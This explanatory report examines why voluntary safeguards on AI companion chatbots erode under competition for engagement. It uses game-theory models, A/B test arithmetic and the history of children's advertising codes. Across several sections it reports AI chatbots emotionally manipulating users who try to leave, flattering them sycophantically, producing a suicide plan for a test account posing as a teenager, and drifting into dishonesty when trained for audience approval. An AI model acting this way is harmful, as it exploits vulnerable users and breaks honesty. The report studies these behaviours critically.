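# Why voluntary safeguards on AI companions erode when companies compete for engagement, and what the history of industry self-regulation predicts

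## AI companions, their safeguards and how a safeguard erodes

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs, or a person uses, for a continuing personal relationship. The person may treat it as a friend, confidant, romantic partner or informal therapist. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write human-sounding replies. A safeguard is a feature or rule meant to reduce harm to users, such as a message that gives a suicidal user a helpline number. Companies adopted many safeguards voluntarily, though some governments have begun to require them.

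Some products, including Replika, Nomi, Chai and Character.AI, exist only for companionship. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes their usual features: a persistent personality, expressions of affection, a memory for personal details, and often an avatar, a voice, or messages that the app sends unprompted. General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini have fewer of these features, but people also use them for company. According to Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, people who come to rely on a chatbot as a friend or therapist often began by using it for work tasks and extended their trust from there.

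This is why the definition depends on use as well as design. JCOTS's study for the Virginia legislature, *AI Chatbots* (2026), found no meaningful policy distinction between "AI companions" and other chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, because the risks come from the language model and design features that both share. But a definition this broad also covers many people whose attachment is slight, and a rule that suits a romance app may suit a homework helper badly. American Action Forum's *AI Companions* records that industry critics made much the same complaint about the definition in California's chatbot law.

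### Who uses them

Survey estimates of AI companion use range from 4% to 72%, partly because the surveys cover different ages but mostly because they ask different questions.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About half use chatbots, and about a quarter use them daily. Far fewer report using them for emotional support or advice (10%) or companionship (4%, still some ten million people), according to a chart from the same survey, Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

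*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), which reports a May 2026 survey at Elon University, gives a much larger figure for companion users, 27% of adult internet users. That figure includes people who used chatbots for amusement. About two-thirds of these users had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, while 20% had turned to one when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Still, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. Most of them use general assistants. In the previous six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI.

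The same spread appears among teenagers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted in autumn 2025, found that 64% use chatbots, 16% have had casual conversations with them and 12% have sought emotional support or advice from them. A few months earlier, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once. The most common reasons in that survey were entertainment and curiosity, so the Pew figures are a better guide to how many teenagers confide in a chatbot.

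Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, provides some evidence on dependence among younger users. Of those who use AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and 20% (42% of daily users) said a month without it would be hard. Among daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. A single survey cannot show whether lonely children seek out AI or heavy use makes children lonelier.

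### How they earn money

A companion company can sell subscriptions, advertising, or extras inside the app. Character.AI sold all three, and its bankruptcy filing of October 2026 showed how its revenue compared with its costs. Koebler (2026) reported on the filing for the news site 404 Media in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the main figures. Subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million a month and total revenue at $5.3 million, while computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025. The company launched in-app advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month in 13 months, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. Revenue still did not cover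 costs, and the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if no suitable buyer came forward.

Liu (2026), in *一家AI明星公司申请破产*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that a former chief executive put the company's audience at more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the platform, and its annualised revenue at just over $30 million. That is about $1.50 per user per year.

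Engagement is the industry's word for how much people use a product. Companies measure it by daily users, session length, messages sent or the share of users who return. Each source of income depends on it differently. Advertising revenue rises with the time users spend viewing advertisements. Subscription revenue depends on users wanting to renew, but under a flat fee each extra hour of chat adds computing costs and no revenue. In-app purchases depend on how badly a user wants a particular character or feature at that moment. Investors may also fund a company for its audience long before that audience produces revenue. Engagement competition occurs when companies gain revenue or investment by holding more of users' time and attention than others do.

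General assistants are moving in the same direction. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would introduce advertising on ChatGPT's free tier. Goutbeek argues that emotional attachment can make a chatbot hard to leave, just as having a circle of friends on Facebook made that site hard to leave. The paper's example is GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that the company withdrew in 2025 and restored within days after attached users protested. The episode is good evidence that attachment binds customers to a product, but weaker evidence that companies set out to create that attachment.

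### The main safeguards

Six safeguards come up again and again in company promises and in the new laws.

- A crisis referral directs a user who writes about suicide or self-harm to a helpline or another human service. The need is large: Fraser and colleagues, working from OpenAI's own figures, put suicide-related conversations on ChatGPT at more than a million a week.
- A break reminder is a message that appears after a set period of use and suggests stopping for a while.
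- Age assurance is any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. JCOTS distinguishes asking for a birthdate, inferring age from behaviour on the platform, and checking a document such as a driving licence. A child can defeat the birthdate question by lying.
- Limits on sexual content block erotic text, images or roleplay, either for minors or for everyone.
- Limits on minors' open-ended chat stop users under 18 from holding free-form conversations with a character, though they may leave other parts of the app open to them.
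- Limits on sycophancy and emotional pressure concern the chatbot's manner. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. Emotional pressure includes replies that tell a departing user it is too soon to go, a tactic that Harvard Business School researchers found in companion apps, as American Action Forum reports.

The last of these safeguards addresses behaviour that users notice. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said their bot at times agrees with them too much, and 27% said it at times wants to keep them talking. This safeguard is also the hardest to check from outside. Anyone can type a worrying sentence into an app and see whether a helpline number appears, but one conversation can't show that a model has become slightly more flattering than it was a few months earlier.

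### When a safeguard holds, and how it erodes

A safeguard holds if it is still in force, the company still follows it, and it still reduces the harm or behaviour it is meant to reduce. A break reminder that every user swipes away unread fails the third condition, even if it is in force and the company follows it.

A safeguard erodes when it fails to hold, and this erosion takes four forms. Suppose a company called Wren sells a companion app. Wren promises that the app will interrupt every conversation after an hour to suggest a break, and that users under 18 will not have access to open-ended chat.

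*Withdrawal.* Wren releases a new version of the app without the reminder and deletes the promise from its safety page.

Wren keeps the reminder but *weakens* it, moving it from one hour to three and replacing the full-screen pause with a line of small grey text.

In a breach, for example, the safety page still promises a reminder after an hour, but the reminder never appears in voice calls because the team that built the voice feature left it out.

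A safeguard can erode through *displacement*. Wren bans teenagers from open-ended chat and strictly enforces the ban. Its teenage users move to a rival app without such a rule, or to Wren's own new storytelling game, where they have much the same conversations with the same characters.

A company can breach a safeguard without meaning to, as the voice example suggests. Language models are hard to control over long conversations, and a safeguard can fail within a single one. Goutbeek describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, whose researchers opened ChatGPT accounts posing as 13-year-olds. After 65 minutes, the chatbot produced a detailed suicide plan. Displacement, by contrast, could escape an auditor who checked only whether Wren's chat app obeyed its own rule, because the app would comply fully.

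### Pledges, codes and co-regulation

Promises also differ in who makes and enforces them. The simplest kind is a single company's pledge, which the company writes, interprets and can change at will, and it checks its own compliance. An industry code is a set of rules that several companies adopt together, usually through a trade body. Both are voluntary codes, meaning that no law requires companies to adopt them. Under self-regulation, an industry writes, monitors and enforces its own rules. Under co-regulation, a public authority approves, supervises or can enforce the industry's rules.

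When companies compete, one that makes a pledge alone may lose users to rivals that have promised nothing. An industry code sets the same rules for all its members but doesn't bind companies that stay out, and a new companion app can reach the market quickly. Co-regulation can cover companies outside the code, if the authority has the power and staff to find them.

Fraser and colleagues compared OpenAI's published safety measures, an example of self-regulation, with the companion laws of New York and California and an Australian online safety code that the eSafety Commissioner administers under statute. They call OpenAI's approach world-leading on unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots, but light on accountability and transparency. The Australian code is strong on accountability and on restricting access and content, but could do more about unhealthy relationships. On this evidence,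 self-regulation can produce more ambitious rules than statutory regulation, but with less assurance that companies will follow them.

### Why compare them with children's advertising, alcohol and gambling

AI companions are too new to have much of a track record. The nearest precedent is social media, and JCOTS concludes that voluntary commitments there were largely ineffective. Advertising to children, alcohol marketing and gambling have had written codes for longer. They also have complaints procedures and outside studies of how companies behaved under those codes.

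AI companion companies also face some of the same pressures as alcohol and gambling companies, which draw a disproportionate part of their revenue from heavy users, some of whom are in difficulty. Some evidence suggests a similar overlap among companion users. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a Harvard case study of Replika, whose internal research found that heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma or the loss of a job. This is a secondhand account of one company's research, so it doesn't establish that the pattern holds across the industry.

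Harm from advertising, drinking and gambling often builds up slowly, which makes it hard to trace to any one advertisement, drink or bet. Much of the concern about AI companions is also about gradual harm. Goutbeek cites a randomised trial with 3,532 participants in which relationship-oriented AI increased emotional attachment. People assigned to more frequent use reported no measurable gain in well-being but a stronger desire to keep using it. The comparison fits poorly with the suicides that prompted the new laws, which were sudden and visible. The clearest parallel with advertising to children is that companions also attract people whose judgement is still developing.

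The comparison is weaker in one important respect, because most of the older codes govern advertisements, whereas companion safeguards govern the product itself. A brewer that keeps its posters away from schools still sells the same beer, but a companion company that stops its chatbot from pleading with users to stay has changed its product, and perhaps the part that some customers liked best. The record of advertising codes may therefore understate the pressure on companion safeguards. Gambling is a closer comparison because some of its rules, such as deposit limits, apply to the product.

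Companions are also harder to monitor, because conversations with them are private, while anyone can see a brewer's poster and complain about it. But unlike a brewer, which cannot impose a safeguard on every drinker, a companion company runs its software centrally and can add a safeguard to every conversation overnight, or remove one just as fast.

The comparison does not imply that companions do as much harm as drink or gambling. Goutbeek's review includes clinical studies in which therapy chatbots reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety relative to a waiting list, and experiments in which companions eased loneliness. A badly chosen safeguard could remove some of these benefits.

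### Three legal approaches

A backstop is a legal consequence that applies if a voluntary safeguard fails, and lawmakers have three main ways to supply one. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable or proportionate steps against foreseeable harm, but leaves the choice of steps largely to the company. A design code specifies features that a product must or must not have. Liability lets a court order a company to pay or to change its conduct after harm or unlawful conduct. In October 2024, a bereaved mother sued Character.AI seeking such an order, alleging that the product's design was defective.

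## Work out what a safeguard costs the company that keeps it

A backstop matters most where a company gains by dropping its safeguard. The company can see part of that gain in its own accounts. For example, a break reminder ends some sessions early, and shorter sessions show fewer advertisements. The rest of the gain depends on rivals, because users who find one app restrictive can move to another. So a company may drop a safeguard even if it believes that everyone, itself included, would be better off with it.

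### The game between two companies

Suppose Wren, the invented companion company, has one rival, Finch, and each must decide whether to keep a break reminder. The table shows what each would earn in one period, in millions of dollars.

| | Finch keeps the reminder | Finch drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Wren keeps the reminder** | Wren 10, Finch 10 | Wren 5, Finch 14 |
| **Wren drops it** | Wren 14, Finch 5 | Wren 8, Finch 8 |

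The figures are made up. If both companies keep the reminder, each earns R = 10. A company that drops it alone holds its own users longer and draws some from its rival, so it earns T = 14 and the rival earns 5. If both drop it, neither draws users from the other, and each earns only P = 8 because it pays for longer conversations and loses some people who tire of the app.

In a single round, if Finch keeps the reminder, Wren earns 14 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If Finch drops it, Wren earns 8 by dropping it and 5 by keeping it. Wren earns more by dropping the reminder whatever Finch does, and the same is true for Finch. Both therefore drop it and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising beforehand to keep the reminder doesn't change the outcome unless breaking the promise carries a penalty.

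This result depends on the order of the payoffs. If people liked the reminder so much that a company lost users by dropping it, T would be below 10 and both companies would keep it on their own. If P were above 10, both companies would earn more without the reminder. Even a perfectly enforced code would then be against their interests, and they would adopt one only under outside pressure.

### Repeated play and slow discovery

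Companies compete month after month, so breaking a promise today can hurt a company later. Suppose Wren and Finch both keep the reminder until one sees that the other has dropped it, and then both go without it for good. Let d be the weight a company gives to the next period. If d is 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today. A company has a low d if it is impatient or may not survive to the next period.

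Keeping the promise forever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Breaking it brings T once and P in every later period. Keeping is at least as good when

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (14 − 10)/(14 − 8) ≈ 0.67.

A company that is running out of money, as Character.AI was in 2026, may fall below that threshold no matter how much it values its reputation.

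The calculation assumes that Finch discovers the breach after one period. If the breach goes unseen for k periods, Wren earns T in all of them and P only afterwards. Breaking the promise is then worth [(1 − d^k)T + d^k P]/(1 − d), and the condition for keeping it becomes

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With k = 4, d must be at least the fourth root of 0.67, which is about 0.90, and with k = 12 it must be at least about 0.97. A company may therefore be patient enough to keep a promise that its rival can check every month, but not one that takes a year to check.

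Limits on sycophancy are hard to check from outside, so they require more patience from companies than other safeguards do. Until Finch can establish that Wren's chatbot has become more flattering, it knows only that it is losing users, which could have many causes. If Finch stops cooperating on suspicion alone, the code may collapse even though nobody had broken it.

The two-company game also overstates how likely a code is to survive in a crowded market. A new app can gain many users by ignoring the code and has hardly any earnings to lose if the code collapses.

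### How large a penalty must be

A penalty can change the choice even in a single round. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the sum the company then pays. Wren gains 4 by dropping the reminder if Finch keeps it, and 3 if Finch drops it. If the expected penalty is above 4, Wren does better to keep the reminder whatever Finch does. Below 3, both companies drop it as before. Between 3 and 4, each company does best by doing the opposite of the other, so probably one will keep the reminder and the other will drop it.

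When detection is unlikely, the actual sum has to be far larger than 4. With a one in four chance of being caught, it must exceed 16, more than Wren earns in the whole period, and with a one in ten chance it must exceed 40.

Smaller penalties still help companies that expect to stay in business. Suppose dropping the reminder carries an expected penalty of 2 in every period, whatever the other company does. T falls to 12 and P to 6. With k = 4, the condition becomes d^4 ≥ 2/6, so d need only be about 0.76 instead of 0.90. If the fine were public, Finch would also learn of the breach sooner, which would reduce k. So a law too weak to make companies keep the reminder by itself could be enough to sustain an industry code.

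### Self-regulation to keep the law away

Companies may also adopt a safeguard because it makes a stricter law less likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this idea for industrial pollution. In the model, companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to pay to organise and lobby for a stricter rule. Because lobbying is expensive, consumers will accept somewhat less than a law would give them, so companies need to offer only that much.

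How much the companies offer depends on how hard it is for the public to organise. If organising is very hard, companies face no threat and do nothing. As it becomes easier, they offer more. But if it becomes very easy, satisfying the public may cost more than fighting the law, and voluntary restraint can stop altogether.

Pre-emption invites free-riding because each company would like the others to bear the cost of keeping the law away. A company will still keep its safeguard if its own conduct decides whether the law comes. If any breach in the game above brought a law costing each company 5, Wren would earn 14 − 5 = 9 by dropping the reminder alone. That is less than the 10 it earns when both companies keep the reminder, so Wren keeps it as long as it expects Finch to do the same. But in a market of fifty apps, a small one could reasonably expect its breach to make no difference to the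 legislature.

Some evidence supports the theory. In the 1998 working version of their paper, Maxwell and colleagues examined US releases of 17 toxic chemicals that no regulation then restricted. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and states with more conservation-group members per head had lower releases for each dollar of output. But those states may differ in other ways, and there are no figures from before 1987, when companies first had to report releases. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. The theory doesn't cover every case, though. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* points out that companies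 often join public voluntary agreements when there is no strong threat of regulation.

The main difficulty in applying the theory to AI companions is that Maxwell and colleagues treat voluntary restraint as binding, for instance because a company has built cleaner equipment into its plant. A companion company can reverse a safeguard with a software update. It could announce one while a bill is before the legislature and weaken it after the bill fails, and campaigners would then have to organise all over again. The model's most reassuring result, that pre-emption can leave both companies and consumers better off than regulation, depends on the same assumption. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting when companion companies will adopt safeguards than how long they will keep them.

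### When engagement misleads the company

So far Wren has known exactly what it gains from longer sessions. But a company might also drop a safeguard because it sincerely believes users dislike it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that aims only to make its users happy and judges their happiness by how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

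The model concerns a feed of posts or videos. Each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a considered self, which knows whether the visit is worth the time. After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, impulse carries the user on to another item with probability m, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". An item is worth v on average while the considered self is interested and nothing afterwards. The time would have been worth W per item elsewhere. The expected session length L and the expected benefit to the user B are

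L = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

B = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m).

In each formula, the part before the middle plus or minus sign covers the time the user wanted to spend, and the rest covers the time after that. An example with v = 2 and W = 1 shows why session length is a poor guide to benefit.

| Content | q | m | Session length | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
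| Better content | 0.89 | 0 | 9 items | 9 |
| More moreish content | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 items | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.80 | 0.85 | none | none |

Better content and more moreish content both lengthen the session from 5 items to 9. The company sees the same improvement either way, although the user gains from better content and loses from more moreish content. In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off than not visiting, so the considered self stays away. The company sees engagement rise steadily until the user quits "cold turkey".

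A break reminder gives the considered self a chance to act, which amounts to lowering m. Sessions get shorter, and a company that treats session length as a measure of satisfaction will conclude that the reminder annoys people. Even a company with better motives would make this mistake unless it had other information, such as whether users are glad afterwards that they stayed.

In the model, today's session has no effect on what the user wants tomorrow. This simplification limits what we can learn from the model about companions, because people can become attached to them.

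### Measurements of the temptation

Several experiments indicate roughly how much engagement a company gains by doing what a safeguard would forbid. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They sent 200 farewells to each of six apps, 1,200 in total, after a language model had played the user for four exchanges. Five of the apps responded with some form of emotional manipulation, in 37% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness companion called Flourish run by a public benefit corporation, never did.

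They then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built, said goodbye and received one of six replies. People who got a neutral reply stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. Those who got a hint that the companion had one more thing to tell them stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Replies that used guilt, pressure to answer or a roleplayed grab of the arm kept people for averages of between 42 and 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained why people stayed. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

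Some of these tactics risk driving users away. Another 1,137 adults each read one of the replies and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average was 46 for a neutral reply, 70 for a needy one and 74 for one in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm. It was 43 for a reply hinting that the chatbot had something left to tell, which was not statistically different from neutral. Fear of losing customters might therefore keep a company from using clinginess and threats, but not from using such hints, the tactic that worked best.

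Even so, banning that tactic should only slightly reduce the time people spend with the app. In three sets of conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined before the experiment, between 12% and 23% contained a goodbye. If the tactic adds 82 seconds to each of those, the average across all conversations rises by roughly 9 to 19 seconds. The participants were paid and new to the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the effect grows or wears off when an app uses the tactic every night.

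A company can also lose a safeguard without deciding to remove it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would win over an audience. Another model played the audience as 20 different characters and chose between competing versions. The researchers trained the writing models on the versions it chose and, in some runs, also on the reasons it gave. They instructed the writing models to remain truthful.

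Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons. The largest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation went from 1.7% to 4.8% as the model's win rate against its untrained version reached 57.5%. Llama's posts also won more often after the same kind of training, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In Qwen's sales pitches, one form of training raised misrepresentation from 0.9% to 1.4% with almost no gain in sales. Competition for an audience can evidently erode honesty, but the loss of honesty is not proportional to the gain in audience. El and Zou did not test a companion app, though they did check one sales result with people, who preferred the trained model's descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons.

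The evidence on sycophancy bears more directly on companionship. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who had a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted it more. They also said they were more likely to return to it, by about half a point on the rating scale, according to the study's 2025 preprint.

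In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which. Asked which they would most like to keep using, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. They chose it because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, those given the sycophantic version ended slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact than those given the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with other people.

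Making a chatbot's tone warmer can weaken a safeguard as a side effect. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report that chatbots trained to sound warmer became up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to endorse a user's mistaken beliefs. A company that adjusts its chatbot's tone to please users may therefore make it more sycophantic without changing any rule about sycophancy.

Most of these studies measure what people say they would do after one conversation. They show that the temptation exists, but the amount of money involved depends on the company.

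### Estimating the cost from an A/B test

A company can measure how a safeguard affects engagement by running an A/B test, which randomly gives some users a version of the product with the safeguard and the rest a version without it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of tuning conversational models on live users, describes two useful measures. Engagement breadth is how many people use the product on a given day, and engagement depth is how much those people use it.

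Suppose Wren has five million users and earns its money from advertising. For two weeks it keeps the hourly break reminder for 100,000 of them and removes it for another 100,000.

| | With reminder | Without reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users active each day | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| Minutes per active user | 60 | 63 |
| Minutes per user, active or not | 18.00 | 19.09 |

Removing the reminder adds 1.09 minutes per user per day. Each minute brings in 0.10 cents of advertising and costs 0.04 cents of computing, which leaves 0.06 cents. Across five million users and 365 days, the reminder costs Wren about $1.2 million a year, or 6% of what it earns after computing costs. Wren should include the test's margin of error in this estimate. If the true difference could plausibly be from 0.4 to 1.8 minutes, the cost could be from $0.4 million to $2 million.

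The same test gives the opposite answer for a company that charges a flat subscription, even if its users behave the same way. The extra minutes they spend without the reminder bring in no revenue and add about $0.8 million in computing costs, so the reminder saves the company money unless it drives subscribers away.

A two-week test is too short to show how the reminder affects trust. Suppose that 10% of users leave each month with the reminder and 11% without it. The average user then stays for 10 months with the reminder and 9.1 months without it. Wren earns 32.4 cents a month from a user with the reminder and 34.4 cents from one without, so over a user's whole stay it earns $3.24 with the reminder and $3.12 without. Wren therefore makes more money by keeping the reminder if removing it would cause one more user in a hundred to leave each month. The test would not detect those departures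 if they began only after several months.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an early result can mislead. In the trial, apparently part of the research that Goutbeek cites, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the more reserved versions more engaging.

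The commercial advantage may persist despite that finding. Over the same four weeks, people became sadder when conversations ended, and more so with the relationship-seeking versions, which also increased their intention to seek AI companionship in future. A longer test might show that users enjoy the product less but are more reluctant to give it up, which a company could see as a good result.

Even a year-long test would miss some of the costs. If a newspaper reports that Wren's app harmed a teenager, users in both groups will hear about it and both groups will shrink, so comparing them won't reveal the loss. A test inside one app also can't measure the effects of competition. It leaves out the people a looser app would attract from Finch, so it understates T, and it leaves out Finch's response, which would bring Wren's earnings down from T towards P.

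Companies can also overestimate gains when they run many tests and keep the winners. *SAGE* (2026) describes eight rounds of changes to Ash, a mental health chatbot, that aimed to bring more users back the next day. Each round ran for about 48 hours. The winning results added up to a 29.4% improvement, but separate product records showed 13.7%. Each round's winner had won partly by chance, which inflated its measured result. Similarly, a company that tests removing several safeguards and acts on the most profitable result will overestimate what that safeguard was costing.

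A company that measures only user reactions can count a change as a success even when it makes the model worse in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes another live test, in which training a model to earn "love" reactions raised them by as much as 28%, but the most heavily trained version began to end conversations unnecessarily.

### When engagement reflects a real benefit

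People also use things because they benefit from them, so a safeguard that reduces engagement may take away something valuable. A mental health chatbot can't help someone who never returns. Retention can also improve without longer sessions. In a live test in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), the share of users who came back within seven days rose by 2.6 percentage points, while the total time they spent did not change. In simulations, the same method made users more appreciative. These results look more like the effect of "better content" in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues than of moreish content.

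Return visits are hard to interpret, however, because apps also encourage them. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Other apps express worry when a user has been away.

Trials that measure well-being directly provide better evidence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who used a chatbot for four weeks became slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less and grew more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the changes in loneliness and socialising could have come from something else, such as the holidays.

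*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoided that problem by assigning some people to Replika and others to word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 21 days of daily use among 183 people had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. In a follow-up four weeks later, the word games proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the assumption that companions are inherently addictive, although a trial of that size could miss a serious effect on a few people.

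Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks with relationship-seeking AI had no discernible effect on emotional or social health on average, although it briefly lifted people's mood. About 45% of participants came to both like and want the chatbot more. Another 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependency. The relationship-seeking versions produced roughly one more case of that pattern for every 23 people than the relationship-avoiding versions did.

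On this evidence, neither a company nor a regulator can tell from additional use alone whether a product is helping or harming people. The 45% and the 23% would look much alike in a retention report. To tell them apart, a company would have to ask users how they feel about the product as well as record how often they open it, and keep asking for more than a month.

### Safeguards that cost little or attract users

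Some safeguards may need no outside enforcement because dropping them isn't profitable. The farewell experiments suggest this is true of a rule against clingy or threatening replies, which kept people for less than a minute longer and made them much more likely to want to leave for good. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people preferred a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot to an intensely relationship-seeking one, so a limit on extreme displays of affection would also cost a company little. But the level people liked most also produced the most attachment, so a limit strict enough to reduce attachment would have to be set below the level they liked most.

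A reputation for restraint might even attract customers. In the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 45% of people preferred a neutral or challenging chatbot to the sycophantic one, and those who chose the challenging version tended to say it gave the most objective advice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' online comments, found people who had stopped using AI for emotional matters because of its flattery. Many believed companies had made it flattering to keep them engaged.

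A company can profit from restraint only if users can recognise it, though. They can see a break reminder, but they would struggle to tell an honest chatbot from a skilful flatterer, and people in these experiments trusted the flattering one more. Even if the market has room for one restrained company, that doesn't protect the users of the others. If 45% of people choose an app that challenges them, the other 55% will still be talking to one that agrees with them, and they may include the people who most need a second opinion.

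## Check what the code covers: advertising to children

An industry code can have the same limit as one company's restraint. Every signatory may follow the code while the people it should protect still see most of the harmful material from sources it doesn't cover. The first test of a code is therefore to compare what it covers with everything that reaches those people. Food advertising to American children is a useful case because researchers have counted both.

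### From a review unit to a pledge

The American advertising industry set up the Children's Advertising Review Unit in 1974 to police advertisements aimed at children. The unit looks for those that are deceptive, unfair or inappropriate, whatever the product, so an honest advertisement for a sugary cereal can pass. *To quell obesity, who should regulate food marketing to children?* pointed out in 2005 that the unit's funders included Kellogg, Kraft and McDonald's.

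In 1978 staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed much stronger rules. These would have banned television advertising to children too young to understand that it was meant to sell them something, and kept advertisements for the most sugary foods away from older children. Broadcasters, advertisers and food companies fought the plan. In 1980 Congress took away the Commission's power to make rules against children's advertising for being unfair, and the Commission dropped the proposal the following year.

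The threat of a law returned in 2006. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded that food marketing put children's health at risk. It recommended that Congress legislate if companies didn't voluntarily shift their television advertising towards healthier foods. That November, ten companies and the Council of Better Business Bureaus launched the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI). The Council's successor, BBB National Programs, now runs the initiative and also has a programme for AI chatbots. The timing fits the theory that companies restrain themselves to make a law less likely.

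### What counts as advertising to children

Companies that join CFBAI promise to advertise either no food to children or only foods that meet certain nutrition criteria. The promise applies to "child-directed" advertising. BBB National Programs' *CFBAI Core Principles, 8th Edition* (2026) defines this on television as advertising for which children aged 2 to 12 make up at least 30% of the expected audience. Some companies used a threshold of 50% until 2010, when 35% became the minimum standard. The threshold fell to 30% about a decade later. Until 2023, the code covered only children under 12.

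The threshold is based on children's share of the audience, not their number. Suppose a cartoon draws 200,000 children and 100,000 adults, while a talent show draws a million children and four million adults. The code covers the cartoon, where children are 67% of the audience, but not the talent show, where they are 20%, even though five times as many children watch the talent show. Alcohol codes also use audience thresholds.

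The code also leaves out some kinds of marketing. *Protecting Children From Harmful Food Marketing* noted that the early pledges didn't cover packaging or shop displays, both of which companies often design to appeal to children. The code still doesn't cover them.

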